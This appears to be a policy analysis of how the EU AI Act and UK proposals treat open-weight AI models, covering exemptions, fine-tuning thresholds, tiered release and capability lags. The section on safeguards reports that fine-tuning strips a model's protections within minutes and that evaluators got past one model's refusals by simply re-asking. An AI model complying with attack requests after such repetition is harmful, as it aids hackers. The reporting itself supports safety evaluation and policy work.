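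A company in Seoul uses the same licence for a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations. Despite the licence, the company has to notify the Commission and meet every duty in Articles 53 to 55.

The third developer, in Berlin, trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations. Anyone can download it, but the licence bars companies with more than ten million monthly users. The developer therefore loses the exemption and has to prepare all the ordinary documents, but it has no extra duties for systemic risk. It could regain the exemption by removing that restriction from the licence.

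| Duty | Small free model (Toronto) | Large free model (Seoul) | Restricted licence (Berlin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright policy and training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Not needed, as the company is in the EU |
| Risk assessment, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | Yes | No |

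### When a company that fine-tunes becomes a provider

A firm in Munich downloads the Seoul company's model and fine-tunes it on legal documents. The firm becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The European Commission considers the change significant if the fine-tuning uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model, which here is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A typical job of this kind might take 10^21 or 10^22 operations, so the Munich firm is far below the limit.

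The limit depends on the size of the original model because the same change takes more compute on a larger model. If the firm cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. That gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. The Munich firm's limit would therefore fall by three-quarters if the Seoul company kept its figures secret.

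A firm that crosses the limit normally has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model carries systemic risk, the law presumes that the new version does too, and the firm must notify the Commission and take on the full safety duties. The Commission accepts that few modifications are this large today but expects more in the future.

The compute test works well for the many small firms that adapt a model to their own business, but not for people who remove a model's safeguards, which takes very little compute and can make the model much more dangerous. The Commission could still treat such a person as a provider, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying question is whether the systemic risk has changed significantly. But it would first have to find them, and someone who uploads a modified model under a false name is unlikely to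 comply voluntarily.

Developers can also merge two models by combining their weights, with almost no further training. The guidelines add together the compute used for both, so merging two open models trained with 6 × 10^24 operations each would produce a model above the systemic-risk threshold. The person who merged them would have used hardly any compute, so they would probably not be a provider under the one-third test. It is unclear under the guidelines who would be responsible for the merged model.

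### After the weights have been copied

Providers of models with systemic risk have to keep monitoring them after release, but they receive no logs from copies running on other people's computers. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) suggests methods that don't require logs, such as searching software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. Providers can also work with academics who study the model and pay people to report flaws.

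A provider that also runs its open-weight model in its own products has to monitor it there. A company like Mistral would learn from this how its ordinary customers use the model, but people planning harm have good reason to run a private copy.

Incident reports depend on the same limited information. The code's deadlines start only once a provider knows or suspects that its model was involved, which may never happen. To help providers find out, Samwald and colleagues expect them to check sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to give outsiders a way to report problems. These duties are sensible, but a victim may struggle to recognise a model that attackers have fine-tuned.

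The provider can fix a fault by publishing a new version, or offer tools such as a filter that companies run alongside the model. Both measures help careful users, though these users are probably not the main source of danger.

Withdrawing a model is harder still. The code suggests changing the model's licence as one method, but the Apache licence is irrevocable, so a developer that has used it can change the terms only for future versions. Enforcing even a stricter licence would depend on finding and suing the people who broke it.

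One developer has already withdrawn two image generators, Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, with the Act in mind. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) quotes an announcement on Hugging Face that they had been retired partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements". People who had already downloaded the models could keep using them.

The code also leaves a gap by defining monitoring after release as lasting only until the provider stops making the model available. A provider could therefore take down the download page and argue that it no longer has to monitor the model, even if thousands of copies remain in use. The Commission could reply that the Act requires risk management throughout a model's life, but it would be better to close the gap in the code itself.

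### What the code asks before release

Few measures work after a model's weights are released, so the most useful duties for open weights apply before release. The code does not ban open release of any model, but its testing requirements are demanding when anyone will be able to alter the weights.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires testers to match the skill of the people who might misuse the model. For an open-weight model, this should mean fine-tuning it to bring out dangerous abilities, since attackers can do the same. The tests must also show whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. The code normally requires independent evaluators too, unless the company looks for qualified ones early and can't find any.

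The code's safety margin also has to allow for improvements in the model's capabilities after the tests. An open-weight developer needs a larger margin, because other people may go on improving the model for years.

A company can also release a model in stages, offering it first to vetted users through its own service, watching how they use it, and publishing the weights later. This is probably the most practical of the code's suggestions. It lets the developer correct mistakes while it still can, although a few months with vetted users will not reveal everything the public might try.

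Under the code, a company can skip the independent evaluation of a new model if the model scores no higher than a "safe reference model" on relevant tests and the company knows of no other reason to expect more risk. The reference can be another company's model if the developer has enough information about it, including the weights. This exemption is fair to developers catching up with models already in circulation. It is less reassuring if the reference model was released before July 2025, because such a model can qualify without a full risk assessment, provided there is no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

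### A developer with no presence in the EU

A foreign developer normally needs a representative in the EU, and Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed one. But developers of exempt open models do not need one, so the AI Office may have no contact in Europe for a small free model from abroad.

Open weights give the AI Office one advantage, because it can download the model and test it without the developer's help. It cannot examine a closed model properly unless the company gives it access. The office could use its findings to class an open model as carrying systemic risk or to warn European companies against using it.

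The Commission can fine a developer in Shenzhen, but it will struggle to collect the money or force the developer to act if the company has no assets or sales in Europe. Alibaba has a cloud business and a large online shop in Europe, so it has much more to lose than a small laboratory.

The Commission could also ask a hosting site to remove the model. Hugging Face, which has a large office in Paris, would probably comply. But the Commission's power to order a provider to withdraw a model does not clearly extend to hosting sites, because the guidelines treat the developer that uploads a model as its provider. Copies could also move to other sites within hours.

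Many Chinese developers have not yet met even the simplest duty, which is to publish the training summary required of all providers. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, from the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin, found only one from a Chinese company, MiniMax. The lab could find none from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 has been compared with the larger American models. The later deadline for older models may excuse some of these gaps. The lab has since found 80 summaries in all, many vague or incomplete, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*.

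A developer may clearly exclude the EU from its licence, which shifts the provider's duties to any company that builds the model into a product for Europeans. This keeps the EU's rules in force, but the company may be unable to comply because it cannot summarise training data it has never seen.

Meta's terms for Llama 4 only partly exclude the EU. They do not give people and companies based there the right to use the model directly, but let them use products that others have built with it. This is probably not a clear exclusion under the guidelines, because a clear exclusion has to cover such products too. Meta would then remain the provider, and the discrimination by location would be another reason to deny it the open-source exemption.

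### Too generous or too strict?

In July 2023, well before the Act was final, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others asked lawmakers not to regulate people merely for developing AI components together and sharing them in public. The final text gave them much of what they wanted, though developers of general-purpose models still have the two duties on copyright and training data.

Mistral objected to regulating models at all. In November 2023 its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, compared models to programming languages and argued that safety rules should apply to the products people build with them. The comparison is weak for the most capable models, because a programming language does not help a novice plan an attack. Mistral had presented itself as a champion of open models, so some members of the European Parliament felt misled when it launched its closed Mistral Large model with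 Microsoft's backing in February 2024.

Meta, which refused to sign the code, has mostly complained about uncertainty. In 2024 it withheld from the EU new Llama models that could handle images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment. That summer, Mark Zuckerberg and Spotify's Daniel Ek argued that fragmented and inconsistent European rules were holding back open-source AI. The Commission's guidelines have since resolved some questions about open models, but not in Meta's favour, because they rule out the kind of licence it uses.

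Some researchers think the exemption is too narrow. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) warns academics that an open licence gives them only partial relief and that the right one is hard to choose. The law firm Quinn Emanuel is concerned about cost. It points out that some models over the systemic-risk threshold are much smaller than the best-known ones, and that the extra expense makes their developers less competitive.

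Other critics call the exemption a loophole. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes "open-washing", in which a company claims to be open while withholding important parts of its technology or imposing a restrictive licence. The company avoids regulation and still benefits when outsiders build on its model. The paper appeared in June 2025, before the EU had explained what "free and open-source" meant. The guidelines dealt with restrictive licences a month later but still let companies keep their training data secret.

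EuroProspects reports that 97 per cent of Chinese open-source models have permissive licences but only 12 per cent disclose basic information about their training data. The open-source exemption does not depend on publishing the data, so EuroProspects is not quite right to treat this as a gap between the models and the legal definition of open source. But the figures suggest that many providers are failing in their separate duty to publish a summary of their training data.

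Many developers may also rely on the exemption without checking whether they qualify. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched more than 4.2 million description pages on Hugging Face and found only 1,394 with a relevant reference to the Act. They suspect that some publishers wrongly assume that posting a model there makes it exempt, and cite an earlier study in which only 37.8 per cent of models declared a licence in machine-readable form. The low number of references is less alarming because most of the pages searched describe datasets, demonstrations or small models to which the rules for general-purpose models do not apply.

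A company that abuses the exemption gains little, since it avoids only two sets of documents and perhaps the cost of a representative. A dangerous model that falls outside the rules altogether is a bigger problem. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines a model that designs proteins and could lower the barriers to making biological weapons. Restricting access would be a typical safeguard, but the Act could require it only if the model were classed as carrying systemic risk. The paper finds that this classification does not seem possible under the present law and guidelines, which focus on models that produce language, images or video. If so, a developer could publish the weights of a model like ESM3 without doing the risk assessment that the Act requires for a large chatbot.

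## Proposals to restrict the release of open weights, and the case against them

The EU makes developers of the most capable open-weight models assess the risks before publishing them, but it largely lets the developers decide whether to publish. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants Britain to be stricter. Its report identifies "insufficient safeguards for irreversible release" as the eighth gap, and the chapter on that gap calls for stronger safeguards.

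### The committee's proposal on irreversible release

The committee's concern starts with China, whose developers increasingly publish weights that are easy to adopt and "difficult to control once released". These models are also cheap, so the MPs expect them to spread quickly around the world. AI systems built abroad could then become "widely embedded in the economy" while their abilities improve faster than officials can understand or monitor them.

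The committee's test, whether a release is "irreversible", is better than the licence test in the EU's exemption for open-source models, because a model with a restrictive licence is just as hard to recall as one that people may use however they like.

The natural way to restrict the release of open weights would be through two of the committee's other proposals, which would require safety evidence before release and let a regulator delay a model. A regulator that wrongly approved open weights could not correct the mistake by ordering their withdrawal, so it would have good reason to test them at least as strictly as the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

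### Release in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, whose report for the Centre for Future Generations came out in an academic version in February 2026, have a more detailed plan. They want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, with access narrowing as a model becomes more dangerous:

- Most models would stay open to everyone. Developers would not have to withdraw existing ones, many of which would probably count as low-risk.
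- For a frontier model that exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only vetted researchers could download the weights. The medical databases dbGaP and UK Biobank already screen people in this way.
- Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they use the model without receiving its weights.
- Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

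AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and the tests. They could work with intelligence and biosecurity agencies, which have classified information about real threats, and turn the findings into guidance that other countries can use.

The best argument for common standards is that companies treat similar models so differently. Anthropic warned in 2025 that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. By July, an updated version of DeepSeek's R1, which anyone could download, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues concede that those benchmarks do not measure that risk. R1 may therefore have been less dangerous, but nobody outside the companies could check.

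The tier for vetted researchers is the weakest part of the plan, because it fails if a single recipient leaks the files. Meta gave its first Llama model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights online about a week later. A sandbox avoids this problem. Vetted downloads suit models whose leak would be regrettable but not disastrous, but it is hard to know in advance which models those are.

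### The case for openness

On 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley summit, Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, published a joint statement on AI safety and openness. More than 1,800 people signed it, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and Mistral's Arthur Mensch. They agreed that people can abuse open models but said the same is true of closed ones, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control could protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst".

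In November 2024, Mozilla and Columbia University held the Columbia Convening on AI Openness and Safety in San Francisco, bringing together more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists to work out what safe openness would involve. The meeting produced a research agenda, a survey of available safety tools and a plan for better content filters. The participants thought that openness could improve safety by letting outsiders examine models and build their own protections. They also acknowledged serious gaps, such as a shortage of tests in many languages and weak defences for AI agents. The convening is more useful than the letter, which offers little guidance on what an open developer should do before release.

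#### Scrutiny and research

The AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts much of the case against restricting open weights. Its *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* calls these systems "the lifeblood of open research and innovation in AI" and says they allow many more people to look for faults. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, is impossible without the weights.

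The comparison with open-source software has limits, however. When a volunteer finds a bug in a web server, the maintainers correct the code and most users install the new version. Developers cannot patch a model's ability to write malware in this way, and the people who want that ability will keep the old version. Scrutiny helps most before publication, when the developer can still act on the findings.

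#### Competition

Open models put pressure on prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found in September that the best open model was three points behind the closed leader on a widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much. Some open models are cheaper still. One long run of an AISI hacking test cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Those savings would help small companies, but they would also help a criminal who wants to attack a thousand targets.

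#### Independence from American and Chinese suppliers

A company that downloads an open-weight model can run it without sending data to the developer, and nobody else can change it or switch it off. In July 2026 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee cited US restrictions on Anthropic's latest models as evidence of the risk in relying on AI that another country controls, according to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026). A British hospital with its own copy of an open model would not have to worry about similar restrictions, because nobody could recall the model.

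France has similar hopes for Mistral, which presents its open models as a route to national independence in AI. But Europeans who download a Chinese model gain only partial independence, because they can keep that version but the developer decides whether to release another.

Mozilla's favourite examples are modest: a speech model for the Māori language, a tool that diagnoses cassava disease on a farmer's phone, and a Swiss national model released with its data and training code. A restriction limited to the most capable models would probably not affect the first two. The argument from independence is harder to answer when businesses use open models near the frontier for everyday work, as they increasingly do. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged that GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much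 money.

### The closed developers and the charge of self-interest

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the closed developer Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter Import AI (2026) that the gap was shrinking between "the controllable frontier and the lawless openly diffused frontier". He also thought that open models could seem strong but lack some of the general ability of closed ones.

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, said that an open approach makes AI "ungovernable" (Dellinger, 2026, *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun*). He was reacting to Kimi K3, though he said he might himself accept open weights at that model's level of marginal risk. He was surprised that the Chinese government accepted them.

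OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for defenders to find and fix weaknesses before hacking abilities become widely available. It proposes security requirements for developers, for the services that host and run models, and for the businesses that build on them. Requirements on hosts would matter for open-weight models because most people who use very large ones rent the hardware to run them.

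Critics reply, with some reason, that these companies would profit from restrictions. Cloutier and colleagues describe the fear that cheap and capable open models will turn AI models into a commodity, which they say would be disastrous for the leading developers' profit margins. In 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs*.

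Some supporters of openness have commercial interests too. Wright (2026), in *Research Sheds New Light On DeepSeek’s Safety Risks*, names Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang as the most powerful champions of openness. Nvidia sells chips for running models, and Özcan and colleagues note that a company may give away a model to increase demand for its other products. OpenAI is on both sides of the debate, since it also publishes some weights. It delayed its first open model in years because of safety concerns.

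These points affect who should decide whether a model is safe to publish, but they don't settle whether any given model is. A rule that relies on tests by a public body and also applies to closed models gives Anthropic or OpenAI less opportunity to hold back a competitor than a rule the companies help to write.

### How far open-weight models trail

Several groups have estimated how long open models take to match closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used 70 short hacking tasks and a set of simulated networks. Mozilla looked at the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used an index from the research group Epoch AI. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) counted the days an open model took to reach a score a closed one had already achieved.

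| Estimate | Ability measured | How far the best open model trailed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, models from January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General benchmark scores | 93 days |

The two estimates for hacking in 2026 use different tests, so they do not show that the gap has widened since July. On Raschka's measure, the best American open model was 177 days behind, almost twice as far behind as the leading Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro.

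A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability, because closed models have been improving so fast. In July 2026 the British and American institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint test of the strongest open-weight model at the time. On a benchmark built from flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models scored an average of 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The hardest step is to make the browser run any code the attacker chooses. The most capable comparison models managed this in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none.

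Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network, although TechInformed cautions that one success is weak evidence of how reliably it could do so. AISI's networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. But AISI did little to get the best performance out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly.

AISI concludes that the gap of four to seven months gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to repair their systems before similar abilities become available without safeguards. A hospital that takes a year to replace its software would need longer. Two OpenAI tools recently passed AISI's hardest hacking test. If the lag holds, people could download a model that can do the same by the summer of 2027, though AISI avoids predicting whether open models will repeat the latest jumps.

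### How well safeguards survive modification

Developers of open models have to rely mainly on safeguards inside the model, and AISI found that people can undo the usual ones within minutes, using very little data. Often people don't need to remove the safeguards at all. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any resistance.

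The most promising alternative is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. EleutherAI, a research group, tested this with AISI and the University of Oxford. The method was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, and it did not noticeably harm the model's other abilities. AISI's researchers rank it among their two most important techniques, along with an audit in which testers with full access to the model modify it as an attacker would and measure the worst result.

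Filtering should work better for some dangers than for others. A model can be a good general assistant without knowing how to cultivate a particular pathogen. Hacking ability is harder to remove, because finding a flaw in a program takes much the same knowledge as fixing it. Filtering is also expensive, and it can mistakenly remove useful material or leave dangerous material in. Özcan and colleagues list several other ideas, such as encrypting parts of a model or removing selected knowledge after training, but describe them all as early-stage.

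This evidence undermines the claim that a model is safe to publish because it refuses harmful requests. But it also suggests that a careful developer could publish a strong model that lacks knowledge of the most dangerous subjects. A ban based only on training compute or general ability would prevent such a release.

### What is known about misuse

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, likewise treats the first major terrorist attack using AI as still to come, and makes nine predictions about how it might happen.

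The evidence of lesser harms is clear. People have altered open image generators to make child abuse material and sexual images of real people without their consent, and the developers cannot stop this. Özcan and colleagues also cite cases where misuse began almost as soon as a model was available.

The most serious AI incidents of 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, came from closed developers, so supporters of open weights can fairly say that keeping the weights private did not prevent them. But these incidents are also the easiest to discover, because the companies had logs and eventually published their findings. If a gang uses a private copy of an open model, its victims may never learn which model it was, or that a model was involved. The small number of known cases involving open models is therefore weak evidence that they are safe, and Özcan and colleagues are right to warn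 against waiting for proof of harm. A weakness of their argument is that it would justify restrictions however long the world went without a disaster.

### How to measure marginal risk

Opponents of restrictions usually rely on the marginal-risk argument, also found in Meta's safety framework, that a release does little harm if people can already get similar help elsewhere.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out the standard method for assessing the added risk from open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor identifies a specific threat and asks how large it would be without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then looks for evidence that open models make the threat worse, considers how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, and states the remaining assumptions. Most of the earlier studies they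 reviewed skipped some of these steps. When they applied the method, they found a clear added risk from sexual images made without consent, but little from the automated discovery of software flaws.

The second finding shows how quickly such a judgement can become outdated. In 2024 open models were of little use to a skilled hacker. Two years later AISI was measuring their lag behind the best closed models in months.

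The American models in the Kimi K3 test ran with their safeguards switched off, as TechInformed points out, while the public versions have them on. The test therefore compares the models' capabilities, not how much help an ordinary criminal could get from each. A closed model that could write an attack but usually refuses may help a criminal less than a weaker open model that always complies. So an open release can add risk even when better closed models have been on sale for months.

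Each release also raises the baseline against which the next one is judged. Nobody has good data on this effect, but suppose that 20 of every 1,000 people who want to break into hospital networks could succeed with today's tools. A new open model raises this to 22, and its developer reasonably describes the marginal risk as small. Nine more developers then release slightly better models, each compared with the one before, and 40 people can succeed. Each developer was right about its own release, but together the releases doubled the number of successful attackers. A regulator can avoid this by measuring each model against what was available on a fixed date, as OpenAI does, and by deciding how much total risk is acceptable.

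The benefit of releasing a model's weights should also be judged against what is already available. If ten similar open models exist, an eleventh adds little for researchers or small companies, and delaying it three months for testing does them little harm.

### Would European rules stop a Chinese release?

The most practical objection to any European restriction is that the leading open models are Chinese. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen among the most capable. If the UK or the EU made Mistral hold back a model, people could download a similar or better one from a Chinese developer. Europe would lose a competitor, and the restriction would prevent very little harm.

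One reply is that a rule can apply to use as well as to publication. Britain cannot stop Moonshot from publishing model weights, but it could require safety evidence for any model that a bank, hospital or government department builds into its services. This would protect the economy from faulty models, which is part of the business committee's concern, but it would not stop an attacker abroad.

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work after release if they target the right chokepoints. Cloud companies that rent out hardware for the largest models are an obvious target, though controls on them become less effective as developers produce smaller models with the same abilities.

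Hedlin wants the United States to compete by making safer open-weight models a national priority, so that the world does not depend on Chinese ones. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights, meaning conditional protection from liability. A good American model with filtered training data would give businesses a safer choice, but someone planning an attack would still choose the model that helps most. Competition therefore deals with accidents and dependence better than with deliberate misuse. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it for now.

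Finally, China may impose limits of its own. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases and would simplify licensing for other open-source exports. These controls would fall well short of a ban, but if the licensing covers a model's first publication, Chinese officials would have a chance to stop the release of a dangerous one. Ball and others have wondered why officials have allowed so much open release, and Özcan and colleagues had already asked whether Beijing might restrain its open developers to protect national interests.

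A Chinese pre-release check would serve Chinese priorities, so Europeans could not assume that a model that passed it had been tested for biological or cyber risks. Britain could still use the example in its G20 talks to ask each government with frontier developers to check the most capable weights before they go online. The objection about Chinese releases is strong against Europe acting alone on publication, but much weaker against testing models, preparing defences and seeking an agreement with Beijing.

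### Where the positions divide

The three main positions overlap more than they appear to in debate. EU law combines two of them by applying lighter rules to most free models but the same rules to all of the most capable models, free or not. The evidence on safeguards and on the shrinking gap supports adding stricter checks before release for the few most capable models, provided that someone can define which models those are. The signatories of the 2023 letter are closest to the position in the second row, although they opposed tight control in general and did not ask for particular exemptions.

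| Position | Who holds it | Main argument | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rules for open and closed models | The EU, for models with systemic risk; the companies that signed the Seoul commitments | The danger comes from what a model can do, whatever its licence | Monitoring and withdrawal hardly work once people have copies |
| Lighter rules for open models | The EU, for less capable free models; GitHub, Hugging Face and Creative Commons in 2023; the Manhattan Institute, through a safe harbour | Openness helps research, competition and independence | A low marginal risk for each release can add up to a high total |
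| Stricter rules before open release | The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee; Özcan and colleagues, through tiers | Nobody can undo the release | Governments have no agreed thresholds, and foreign developers can publish anyway |
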